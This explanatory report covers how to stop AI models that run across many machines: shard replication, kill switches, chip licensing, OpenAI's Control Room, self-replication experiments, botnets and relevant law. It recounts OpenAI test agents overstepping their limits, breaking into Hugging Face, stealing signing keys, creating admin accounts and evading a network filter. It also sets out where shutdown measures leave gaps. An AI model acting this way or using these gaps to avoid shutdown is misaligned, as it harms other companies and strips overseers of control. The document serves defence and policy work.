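| 1 | 0.1% | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |
| 3 | 26% | 0.4% | below 0.001% |
| 5 | 73% | 7% | 0.01% |

Random shutdowns are an inefficient way to stop such a model. With three replicas of each of its ten shards, the model runs on 30 hosts, and if a random half of them are switched off, it still has a one-in-four chance of working. But switching off the three hosts that hold the same shard always stops it. Staff who don't know which host holds which shard can be certain of stopping it by switching off any 21 hosts, because the remaining nine can't hold all ten shards. Switching off 20 might not be enough, since the remaining ten could hold one replica of each shard.

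The formula assumes that hosts shut down independently, but real hosts often don't, because those in the same building share a power supply. Suppose the same 30 hosts are spread across buildings that each have a 50% chance of losing power, independently of one another. If the operator puts a complete copy of the model in each of three buildings, the chance that at least one copy survives is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If the operator instead uses ten buildings and puts all three replicas of a different shard in each, the model survives only if all ten buildings keep power, and the chance of that is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

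The formula also holds only if any replica can work with any replica of the next shard, as in Petals. If the hosts instead form three fixed chains, one failure disables a whole chain. With half of the hosts off at random, the chance that at least one chain stays complete is only 0.3%.

Removing a shard works only until another host loads it, which may take just seconds in a data centre. Staff therefore also have to block access to the stored weights.

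### Processes, network, credentials and power

Ending the processes is the most precise method. Staff can end one session or all instances of one model without disrupting users of other models. The method can fail if the orchestrator is still set to restart the processes, or if an agent has started programs on machines that the staff haven't checked.

Cutting the network stops an agent from reaching other machines but lets it keep running on its own host. A model split across hosts is an exception, because it needs the links between them to generate each token.

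Revoking credentials may not take effect at once. Many services accept tokens that are valid for a fixed time, and check only their signatures. Closing an account doesn't cancel the tokens it already has, so a one-hour token may work for up to another hour. Short-lived tokens therefore act much like leases. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, Salesforce's MuleSoft division sells a product that blocks an agent's credentials and can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. Salesforce claims that the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

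Switching off the power stops everything running on a host, including other customers' work. It also erases the contents of memory, which investigators may need. When the power returns, the host may restart and receive new instances from the orchestrator.

The table compares these methods with chips that need a licence. The entries are estimates based on how each method works.

| Method | Speed | What may continue | Harm to others |
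| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End the processes | Seconds to a minute | Restarted instances, programs on other machines | Little, if staff choose the right processes |
| Cut the network | Seconds | Work inside each host | Everyone who uses the same connection |
| Revoke credentials | Seconds, or until tokens expire | Anything that needs no login | Programs that share the credentials |
| Switch off the power | Seconds | Copies on other hosts | Everyone who uses the host |
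| Refuse a chip licence | Up to the length of the licence | Copies on chips without the feature | Everyone who uses the chip |

An operator will usually have to combine these methods. A reasonable order is to pause migration and automatic restarts, block new launches, revoke the agent's credentials, and then end the processes. As a last resort, staff can cut power to hosts that don't respond to commands. If the agent is attacking other companies, however, the operator should cut its network access first, since the other steps take longer to prepare.

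### Chips that need a licence

An agent with administrator rights on a host could interfere with the software meant to stop it. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, raised this problem at an industry conference. According to TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*, he argued that today's safety software is designed on the assumption that the hardware is secure and that people can switch it off, and he called for stop switches built into AI clusters.

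The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, proposed in 2024 that AI chips should work only with valid authorisation. Such a system could work as follows:

1. A licensing authority signs a message that contains the chip's identifier and the limits of its licence.
2. The chip checks the signature with a key that its manufacturer built in.
3. The chip works normally until the licence runs out, and then stops or slows down until a new one arrives.

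A chip licence is a lease that the chip itself enforces. This suits systems that move between machines, because a session or shard needs a licensed chip wherever it runs, and the licensing authority doesn't have to track it. But refusing a licence stops every model on the chip.

How quickly the authority can stop a chip depends on how long its licences last. If licences last a week and the authority decides to stop a chip at a random moment, the chip works for another three and a half days on average. This delay is too long for an emergency, though week-long licences would still prevent long-term use. One-minute licences would be fast enough, but chips would stop whenever they lost contact with the authority, even if a hospital was using them.

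The chip also needs a clock that its owner can't set back, unless the licence covers an amount of computation instead of a period of time. A chip licensed for a week of full-speed work could then run for ten weeks at a tenth of its speed, so this kind of licence limits how much work the chip does but not when it stops.

Petrie and colleagues proposed a more flexible design, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, in 2024. It puts a secure processor next to the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor checks the chip's work against rules that the parties to an agreement can update. It could, for example, allow ordinary use of a model but block a large training run. But it would have to recognise reliably what kind of work the chip is doing, and an owner might disguise one kind as another.

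None of this is ready for use against a determined owner. In their 2025 review, Barnett and colleagues gave their lowest rating to hardware that monitors or restricts how people use a chip, meaning it lacked even working prototypes. They gave their highest rating to controls on whole data centres, such as switching off chips or limiting the connections between them. Axios reports that versions of the licensing technology already exist, but that CNAS thinks engineers would have to harden them against sophisticated circumvention. CNAS also thinks the countries with access to these chips would have to agree to build the mechanism into all the most advanced ones. Chips already sold would remain outside the system.

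Another objection is that licensing gives too much power to whoever signs the licences. That authority could stop a competitor's or another country's chips for reasons unrelated to safety, and an attacker who disabled the authority could stop everyone's. Splitting the signing key among several organisations reduces the danger. If a licence needs signatures from any three of five organisations, it takes three of them to issue or block one. Requiring four signatures makes it harder to issue a licence improperly, but then two organisations are enough to stop the chips.

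Foreign buyers may still buy other chips rather than depend on such an authority. Barnett and colleagues concede that measures like these would greatly expand international governmental authority over AI development. They argue that waiting until dangerous systems are in use would require more invasive measures, which might not work.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off some safeguards for the test. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible. The agents reached the internet through an internal service for installing software, then searched other companies' systems for material that might help them solve the test tasks.

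The models ran on OpenAI's machines, but the agents' commands ran on machines that belonged to others. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the processes that handle its datasets. They also used a customer's program on the cloud platform Modal as a relay, and stored files in an account at another company. The models stayed where they were, so this was not migration, but OpenAI could not clean up all the affected machines by itself.

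The table gives the main events, with times in UTC.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 27 June | Responders trace an alert to the security test. On-call staff advise that they don't need to stop it. |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the installation service offline and revokes the agents' credentials. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests with a rebuilt service. |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again. |
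| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in, without knowing who did it. |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity. |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the test runs. |
| 20 July | OpenAI blocks new runs and connects its agents to the break-in. |
| 23 July | Staff report that all work with the research model's family has stopped, and OpenAI locks the weights. |
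| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more checkpoint from the family. |

These times depend on OpenAI's own account. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research also investigated the incident, but OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI began to stop the agents 11 days and 17 hours after they returned to the internet. Only five and a half of those hours came after the alert of 19 July, so slow detection accounts for 98% of the delay. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also missed or failed to act on earlier signs. A team had noticed some of the unauthorised communication and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage were not aware of its significance.

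In the last five and a half hours, agents took control of a host in one of OpenAI's research clusters and read 956 entries in a store of passwords and keys.

The response went beyond stopping the test runs. In the first hours of 20 July, responders ended six programs the agents had started on the cluster, deleted 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, and closed 311 storage areas the agents had used to exchange messages. OpenAI also removed the test from its index, cut most outgoing network traffic from the research environment, and began to rebuild the affected cluster. If OpenAI had only killed the agents' sessions, another agent could have used the programs and accounts left behind.

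That had already happened with credentials. Some agents had stolen the key that the installation service used to sign its tokens, so they could make valid administrator tokens. Agents running a different model later found this material in storage and used it to regain access. Revoking individual tokens does not help once somebody has the signing key, so the operator has to replace the key, which cancels every token signed with it, including those of honest users.

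Other credentials belonged to users of Hugging Face, and OpenAI had to contact the company about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. An operator can stop its model within minutes, but credentials for other companies' systems may keep working until those companies act.

The checkpoint found on 29 July shows how hard it is to list every copy, even inside one company. It received little traffic, and OpenAI found it ten days after the alert and six days after staff had reported the whole family shut down. According to the technical report, all training and use of the main research model and models derived from it ended on 25 July, two days after staff had reported the shutdown. OpenAI then moved the family's weights to restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations.

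This case was easy in one respect, because the agents were working on internal tests and OpenAI could stop them without interrupting a service for customers.

### OpenAI's emergency procedure

OpenAI's new procedure relies on AI monitors that read a model's written reasoning and its actions. A severe alert from a monitor pages safety, security and research staff at any hour. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on software that ends a test if staff don't respond.

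The rule would have required a pause by about 12:33 in response to the alert of 19 July, two hours before the agents read the 956 passwords and keys. This assumes the alert would have counted as severe, which is uncertain because at the time it indicated only unusual account activity.

OpenAI believes its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but it isn't a fair test of how they would handle a new kind of incident, because OpenAI had improved the monitors for its review using what it learned from this one. Anthropic's monitors did less well on attacks designed to be hard to spot. Axios reports that, of 40 simulated attacks, they missed 20 in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten.

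OpenAI told members of Congress in a letter of 2 September that it was developing automated shutdown, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI is working on a ‘kill switch’*. Later that month, an agent in training used a gap in the network filter to contact an outside chatbot. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff were unsure whether to stop it and ended it by hand two and a half hours later, which was five times the limit if the 30-minute rule applied.

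### Control Room

On 9 November 2026, OpenAI announced a central system for stopping research jobs. As OpenAI's *Control Room* describes it, the system covers every research job that generates output from a model. It works in four steps:

1. When a researcher starts a job, the job's code registers with Control Room and gets an identifier. Jobs with agents also need an approved safety case, which is a written argument that the job is safe to run.
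2. The code sends this identifier with every request to a model.
3. The inference engine, the software that runs the model on GPUs, asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a person or a monitor orders a stop, Control Room marks the identifier as stopped, and the engines refuse further requests from that job.

The stop takes at most 35 seconds from the moment Control Room receives the order. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) attributes the delay to a cache, which handles the large number of permission checks. An engine with a stored permission can keep running for a short time before it has to check again, so the permission works much like a lease. If Control Room fails, the engines refuse all requests. This prevents a job from continuing without supervision, but a long failure would halt all research that uses these models.

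A stop applies to the job's identifier on every engine and for every model, so moving the work to another GPU or switching models doesn't get around it. OpenAI put the check in the engines because researchers often write and change their own job code, while nearly all research uses a few common versions of the engine software. If an orchestrator restarts a stopped job and its code registers again, however, the job might avoid the stop because its new identifier would not be marked as stopped. Staff can prevent this by also withdrawing the safety case, if Control Room checks it at registration.

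ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explains that the job's own code keeps running after the stop. The code gets no more output from a model, but a command that an agent has already started can finish, and the stop does not affect programs on other companies' machines. In the July incident, Control Room could have kept the agents from planning anything new, but responders would still have had to delete accounts, replace keys and warn Hugging Face.

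Control Room covers only research. OpenAI has separate tools for taking down deployments of the models it offers to customers. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results for Control Room, and no figures on how often it has stopped a job or how many of those stops were false alarms. The number of false alarms will affect how freely OpenAI can let monitors stop jobs without a person's approval, since each mistaken stop interrupts a researcher's work.

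## Stopping copies on machines the developer does not control

Control Room works because every request passes through software that OpenAI runs. Someone who has downloaded or stolen a model's weights can run a copy on any hardware with enough memory, and the copy never has to contact the developer. The developer therefore has no list of the machines running the copy and can't stop it by refusing to renew a lease.

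Someone other than the developer can usually still stop the copy. If a company runs an open-weight model on rented GPUs, either the company or the cloud provider can shut it down. Someone running a stolen model won't cooperate, but the cloud provider can close their account once an investigator has found it. Copies on hacked devices are harder to stop because the owners, who could turn the devices off, don't know that a copy is running.

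Oliver Sourbut, who helped develop the RepliBench tests described below, distinguishes breaking out from full escape. A system breaks out when it gets past the limits of its environment. It has fully escaped only if it can keep running where the people responsible for it can't shut it down. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents broke out, but the models stayed on OpenAI's machines, so OpenAI could still stop them. To escape fully, a system would also need its weights, hosts to run them on, and a way to gain new hosts at least as fast as people remove the old ones.

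### Anthropic's experiments with television boxes

Anthropic published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* on 12 October 2026. In it, Zhou and Freeman (2026) conclude that small models may be only months away from being able to spread across cheap household devices without using a data centre. They tested the necessary abilities in separate experiments.

In one test, Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model with 9 billion weights, was asked to set up the software that runs a language model on unfamiliar hardware. It succeeded on eight of nine types of hardware, which included Macs, small NVIDIA computers and a Google TPU.

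They also measured how fast cheap devices can run a model together. They bought 15 off-brand Android television boxes for about $55 each and split Gemma4-26B-A4B, a model with 26 billion weights, across them. The boxes generated 0.39 tokens a second, so a 1,000-token answer would take 43 minutes.

The copying trial used eight emulated Android devices, which were programs in Google's cloud that imitate real ones. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five runs and seven in the other. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights and takes up more than 1 TB, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the devices. As Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* points out, the trial therefore doesn't show that a small model can copy itself across household devices. No other open-weight model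 in the trial completed the sequence without direction from GLM-5.2.

The researchers had also removed some of the usual security from the emulated devices, which is why they call the results an upper bound (Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*).

### Tests on ordinary servers

Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) developed RepliBench, a set of tests from 2025 that breaks self-replication into smaller tasks. They found that the models of the time posed no credible threat of self-replication but succeeded at many of the smaller tasks. AISI reports that in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

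In 2026, the non-profit Palisade Research tested whether AI models could hack into servers with known weaknesses and copy a model onto them. Its paper, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, reports that Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of attempts using a single A100 GPU, and that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, although Claude was copying a Qwen model and not itself. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, Qwen spread from the United States to Canada, Finland and India in one run, and each successful copy took about 50 minutes.

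A model with 27 billion weights succeeded on GPU servers, although no model of that size did in Anthropic's trial. The tasks differed too much to compare the scores directly. Still, the results suggest that small models are closer to being able to spread between servers with good GPUs than between television boxes.

### How much computing power a large fleet would have

Zhou and Freeman based their estimate on Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hacked devices controlled by one group) that had more than two million devices at its peak. If every 15 devices ran one copy of the Gemma model, a botnet of that size could run about 133,000 copies. At 0.39 tokens a second each, the copies would generate 52,000 tokens a second, which Zhou and Freeman equate to the output of about 40 H100 GPUs.

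Five ordinary AI servers hold that many GPUs. Their combined memory of 3.2 TB can hold at most three copies of GLM-5.2, the model that succeeded in the copying trial. Devices in real homes would probably perform worse than those in the test, because the 15 test boxes shared a fast local network, but a real fleet could also include devices faster than television boxes.

The study forecasts that models with up to 30 billion weights will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. The forecast extends the past trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. A small model could reach the same index value and still fail at copying itself, since that requires many steps in a row without a serious mistake. The model would also be too large for one television box. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, said in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*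 that he would have predicted summer 2027 as the time to be really worried.

No confirmed case of a model spreading this way through people's homes seems to have become public by early December 2026, but ordinary botnets of TV boxes are common. In November, Google and its partners dismantled one with more than 1.3 million boxes, according to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026). The same month, the security company HUMAN disrupted BADBOX 3.0, the successor to a botnet that had spanned more than 10 million devices in 2025, as Help Net Security's *Infected TV boxes in BADBOX 3.0 rent out their owners' home internet* (2026) reports. The operators of both botnets used the boxes to commit advertising fraud and to rent out the owners' internet connections. Poorly protected devices are therefore plentiful, but there is not yet a model both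 small enough to run on them and reliable enough to spread.

### The dispute over shutting it down

Zhou and Freeman warn that such a system would be hard to shut down because it has no central point to switch off. Google stopped the botnet in November by taking down the domains and servers that controlled the boxes. If every group of boxes ran its own model and made its own decisions, there would be no such servers to take down.

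Michael Bailey, a professor at Georgia Tech, has studied worms (programs that copy themselves from computer to computer) since the early 2000s and botnets more recently. He doubts that a real system would work this way. He told Engadget that most devices would more likely hold a small program that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network. Defenders could then concentrate on the few machines that give the instructions. Anthropic's trial also depended on a central machine, since switching off the server with GLM-5.2 would have ended the trial.

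Sceptics also point out that copying is slow. From the boxes' measured output, the study estimates that setting up a model on new hardware would take 28–51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B and 71–150 hours for the Gemma model. Ordinary malware can spread to tens of thousands of machines in minutes. Tom's Hardware calculates that a single agent would need about 6,300 years to infect two million devices, even at the fastest rate. But the copies would work at the same time. If every copy of the Gemma model set up one more in 71–150 hours and none failed, 17 doublings would turn one copy into about 131,000 in 50 to 106 days. Defenders would still have weeks to respond.

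Tom's Hardware also expects the network traffic to make such a system very easy to detect. This is a good argument while the weights are being transferred, since the Gemma model's weights take up at least 13 GB at 4 bits per weight. By comparison, one online store of BADBOX 3.0 software served 482.7 GB in 367,023 requests in a month, or about 1.3 MB per request. Once the weights are in place, a model whose layers are divided among machines causes little traffic, so detection would work best while new copies are being set up.

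Few cheap devices can run a useful model alone. Saxton tried the 1-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3 on a small home computer with 4 GB of memory. It generated 13 tokens a second, faster than he could read. But when he gave it a list of three devices it was allowed to control and then asked for a garage light that was not on the list, it tried to switch on the light. The 4-billion-weight version needed about 3.6 GB, but the computer had only 3 GB free, and many television boxes have less than 4 GB in total. This was one evening's test with six prompts, but it fits the study's finding that the models small enough for such devices are not yet reliable.

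Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said Anthropic's post had more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration", according to the Otago Daily Times' *Anthropic warns AI models may soon self-replicate*. Jessica Ji of CSET said the likelihood is not zero but is not yet known. The sceptics are right about today's television boxes, but their arguments about speed and memory are much weaker for GPU servers, where Palisade's copies took less than an hour.

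### Quarantine by internet providers

An internet provider that notices suspicious traffic from a home can notify the customer and quarantine the connection, limiting it to a short list of safe websites until the device is clean. Providers did this against Mirai, a botnet of routers and cameras that disrupted much of the internet in 2016. Quarantine cleared 92% of infections within 14 days, compared with 74% when customers received no notice, according to figures from Anthropic in NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?*. Most of the infections would therefore have ended anyway, but quarantine cut the share remaining after 14 days from 26% to 8%.

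These figures give a rough idea of how quickly a replicating model would have to spread. If infections end at a constant rate, half of them are gone after 7.2 days without notice and after 3.8 days with quarantine. Call this half-life h, and let d be the number of days that a copy needs to set up another. The number of copies then changes by

doublings per day = 1/d − 1/h

and it shrinks if d is longer than h. The table applies this to the study's set-up times, assuming that each copy runs on a single device.

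| Time to set up another copy | Without notice | With quarantine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 28 hours | Doubles every 1.4 days | Doubles every 1.7 days |
| 51 hours | Doubles every 3.0 days | Doubles every 4.8 days |
| 71 hours | Doubles every 5.0 days | Doubles every 13 days |
| 150 hours | Doubles every 47 days | Halves every 10 days |

Quarantine at this rate would reverse the growth only in the slowest case. In the other cases it would give defenders more time, though very little in the 28-hour case.

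A copy divided among 15 boxes is much more fragile because, without a spare box, it stops when any one of them drops out. Even at the slower clean-up rate, half of these copies would lose a box within 12 hours, long before they could set up another copy. The Gemma model on television boxes would therefore disappear even without a quarantine, unless it could replace lost boxes quickly.

These calculations may overestimate how well the clean-up works. Mirai disappears when the owner restarts the device, which probably explains why so many infections ended without notice. Other malware can last much longer. Providers have to detect the infection first, and a false alarm cuts off a household that may depend on its connection for work or medical equipment.

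### Securing devices

Manufacturers can reduce the number of devices that are easy to take over. Britain, for example, has banned easily guessable default passwords on internet-connected products. Bailey says that even misbehaving agents will struggle against well-protected devices, and that the right response looks much like the security work of past decades.

That work has been slow, because people keep old devices for years. Between September 2025 and August 2026, Mirai still accounted for 92.9% of the different malware files that the security company Zscaler found aimed at such devices (Help Net Security, *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks*, 2026). Attackers were still trying a 13-year-old flaw in Linksys routers. Password rules also can't help when the manufacturer is the attacker. Google concluded that the maker of the 1.3 million boxes had installed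 the malware itself and had got around the security tests Google requires for Android devices. Google says it has since fixed that weakness.

Better devices are still worth having, since they also protect people against ordinary malware. But they would do little against a model that spreads within the next year.

### Checking cloud customers

A system that needs better hardware than a television box could try to rent it. Cloud companies can make this harder by checking who their customers are. In AISI's tests, the models were good at choosing and setting up rented machines and at handling cryptocurrency, but they failed completely at a simulated identity check.

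This is some of the best evidence for any of these measures, but it comes from 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. A human accomplice could also pass the check for the model. The check doesn't help if the system breaks into a machine that an honest customer has already rented, as Palisade's agents did with their test servers. The cloud company then has to find the copy and shut it down without destroying the customer's work. Stopping Palisade's run across four countries would have required companies or authorities in each country to act, and a late response in any of them would have left a working copy.

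### Protecting the weights

If nobody outside the company can obtain a model's weights, nobody can start a copy elsewhere. Protecting the weights therefore doesn't depend on finding copies later, but it works only for models that the company has kept private. Even then, an agent could spread another model's weights, as Claude did with Qwen's.

GLM-5.2 and the smaller models in these experiments are already public. A developer can train an open-weight model to refuse to spread itself, but people with the weights can remove that training. Canal says that no robust protection exists, and that almost every published method for removing safeguards worked in his company's work with the research organisation FAR.AI. For open-weight models, the key decision is whether to publish, so developers would have to test for self-replication before release.

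### Emergency options

If copies spread worldwide and these measures failed, governments would have only drastic options. Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, reviewed three of them in 2025: shutting down the internet, using specialised AI programs to fight the rogue system, and destroying electronics with the electromagnetic pulse from high-altitude nuclear explosions. He concluded that they might not work against a system that had already spread worldwide.

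| Option | What might survive | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shut down the internet | Copies that fit on one host, which could spread again later | Payments, communications and many emergency services fail |
| Release AI programs to fight the system | Copies on machines that the programs can't enter | The programs could damage honest users' machines or get out of control |
| Nuclear explosions at high altitude | Copies outside the affected area, on shielded machines or in storage | Long power cuts, many deaths and a risk of nuclear war |

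The entries are judgements about how each option would work, since none has been tried for this purpose. An internet shutdown would be most effective against a model divided among many homes, because its hosts need to exchange data to produce each token. But the internet has no central switch either, so thousands of network operators in many countries would have to take part, and they would need another way to coordinate while the network was down.

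Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) concentrate on controlling data centres. Switching off the chips there would remove the hosts on which a capable model could spread fastest. It would leave the television boxes running, but Anthropic estimates that two million of those are equivalent to only about 40 GPUs. The shutdown would disrupt every hospital and business that uses those chips. Governments would also need to know where the chips are before the emergency begins.

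## What the law requires on location and shutdown

Laws on shutdown usually apply to a product or model wherever it runs, while laws on location mostly apply to chips. Moving a running model from one chip to another therefore seldom triggers a report, and an order to shut the model down may not address the move.

### The stop function in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems, including those used for purposes such as hiring, lending and policing (Annex III) and those built into products such as medical devices and machinery (Annex I). According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The provider builds in this control where technically feasible, or tells the deployer (the organisation that uses the system)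 what to set up.

This duty does not apply yet. *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the postponed start dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

If a bank uses a language model to assess loan applications, the stop function has to halt the bank's system, even if a scheduler moved the session to another host a second earlier. It doesn't have to stop the model, which may be serving thousands of other customers. The words "safe state" matter for agents because an agent may be in the middle of a payment when it is stopped. A recital to the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that such systems should, where appropriate, have built-in constraints that they can't override. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but don't create duties. Even so, this one is a reason to keep the stop function outside the agent's container.

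### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

Under Article 93, the Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it, according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider and can make any commitments the provider offers binding. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

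The Act's definition of a recall, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, includes taking a system out of service or disabling its use. The definition was written for AI systems supplied to deployers and fits open-weight models badly, because the developer can't disable downloaded copies.

This procedure takes longer than a scheduler needs to move a running system. Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's general product rules, which normally include at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect. The Commission can skip this step if the matter is urgent.

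The Commission may also gain a way to find out where a model runs. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reports that draft procedural rules would let the Commission inspect model weights and hosting infrastructure. An inspection would show only where the model was running that day, so the Commission would still need the operator's logs to track later moves.

### Shutdown in American law

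California's legislature passed a bill on AI shutdown, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Before training a very large model, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant ending the model's training and the operation of the model and its derivatives, but only where the developer controlled them. This would have covered instances the developer ran on rented machines, but not stolen or downloaded copies. The developer would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

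California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, doesn't require developers to be able to shut a model down. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. The theft of a model's weights counts as a serious incident only if it leads to death or injury, and routine migration doesn't count. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, doesn't require a shutdown capability either. It also relies on safety plans and incident reports, with a 72-hour deadline for the reports.

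The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives the details. The bill covers systems that cost over $100 million to train and earned at least $500 million from customers in the previous year. Companies would have to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Companies that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

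In late November the bill was still in committee, and it lapses if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January. It would require reports only for incidents that happen outside structured testing and involve a system the company offers to others. The Hugging Face break-in began inside a test and mainly involved an unreleased model, so it might not have met either condition.

California may go further than Congress. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* describes a report that Governor Newsom presented in November 2026. Under the report's proposals, the state could order a company to disable a model that poses an imminent catastrophic threat if the company can't or won't act itself. Companies would also have to prepare shutdown procedures with their cloud providers. But models already running on independent outside servers would be hard to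 disable, according to the report. Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has said he wants to make the recommendations law.

### Tracking chips

The Chip Security Act, the American bill closest to a location law, would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. It was not yet law on 4 December 2026, but Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century.

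The bill's wording has changed. The version that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June gives the department a year to require a mechanism that can reliably verify whether somebody has illegally diverted a chip. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the House bill, the department could also keep a record of each chip's location and end user. Infobae reports that the mechanism could be a signal from the chip, a site inspection or a sworn statement by a company. Timing a chip's replies, the method described earlier, is therefore only one way to comply.

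The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* says a proposed bill would require chipmakers to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users. Moving a model from one lawful chip to another wouldn't trigger this notice, and the bill wouldn't let anyone switch off a diverted chip. Congressman Bill Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before going online.

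Other governments are beginning to collect similar information. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

### Renting chips from another country

A company that can't buy restricted chips may be able to rent them in a foreign data centre. A US Bureau of Industry and Security rule (BIS, 2026) has restricted this since 19 November. It requires a licence when covered chips will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 H100 GPUs, to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or certain other countries. Data centres that already provided more than this have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

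Using one scheduler across several sites may cause them to be counted as one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule adds up "linked data centers", meaning sites connected so that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose a cloud company rents 400 H100s in Norway and another 400 in Sweden to the same Chinese customer. At about 16,000 units per chip, each site has a total of 6.4 million, well under the threshold. If the company lets one scheduler balance work between the sites, the combined total of 12.8 million is over the threshold. The company could therefore need a licence because it connected the sites, although it would not have to report any individual move afterwards.

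According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters are expected to keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers and their owners. For some shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, they must also file monthly reports on the chips, quantities and destinations. These records show who bought or rented the chips, but not which model ran on them.

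The rule may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not an export, and that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it this power. That bill was still pending in early December.

The same rule also removed the export control on model weights in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, the only American measure described here that was aimed at the weights themselves. The control would have required licences for some exports of the unpublished weights of very powerful models, so it could have applied when an operator loaded such a model on a foreign host. The government never enforced it.

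An older proposal, made by the Commerce Department in January 2024, would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and record details such as names, addresses, means of payment and internet addresses. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. The proposal appears never to have become final. It would have helped an investigator find out who rented a machine, but it would not have required anyone to report starting or moving a trained model.

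### Where a session may go

The rules most likely to restrict a scheduler are about users' data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may send personal data outside the European Economic Area only to countries that the Commission considers safe, or with safeguards such as standard contract terms. A session's token list can contain a user's name, illness or salary, so an operator in Frankfurt that moves the session to another company's hosts outside the area is probably making such a transfer. Sending the KV cache instead is unlikely to change this, since the cache is computed from the same text and may reveal it.

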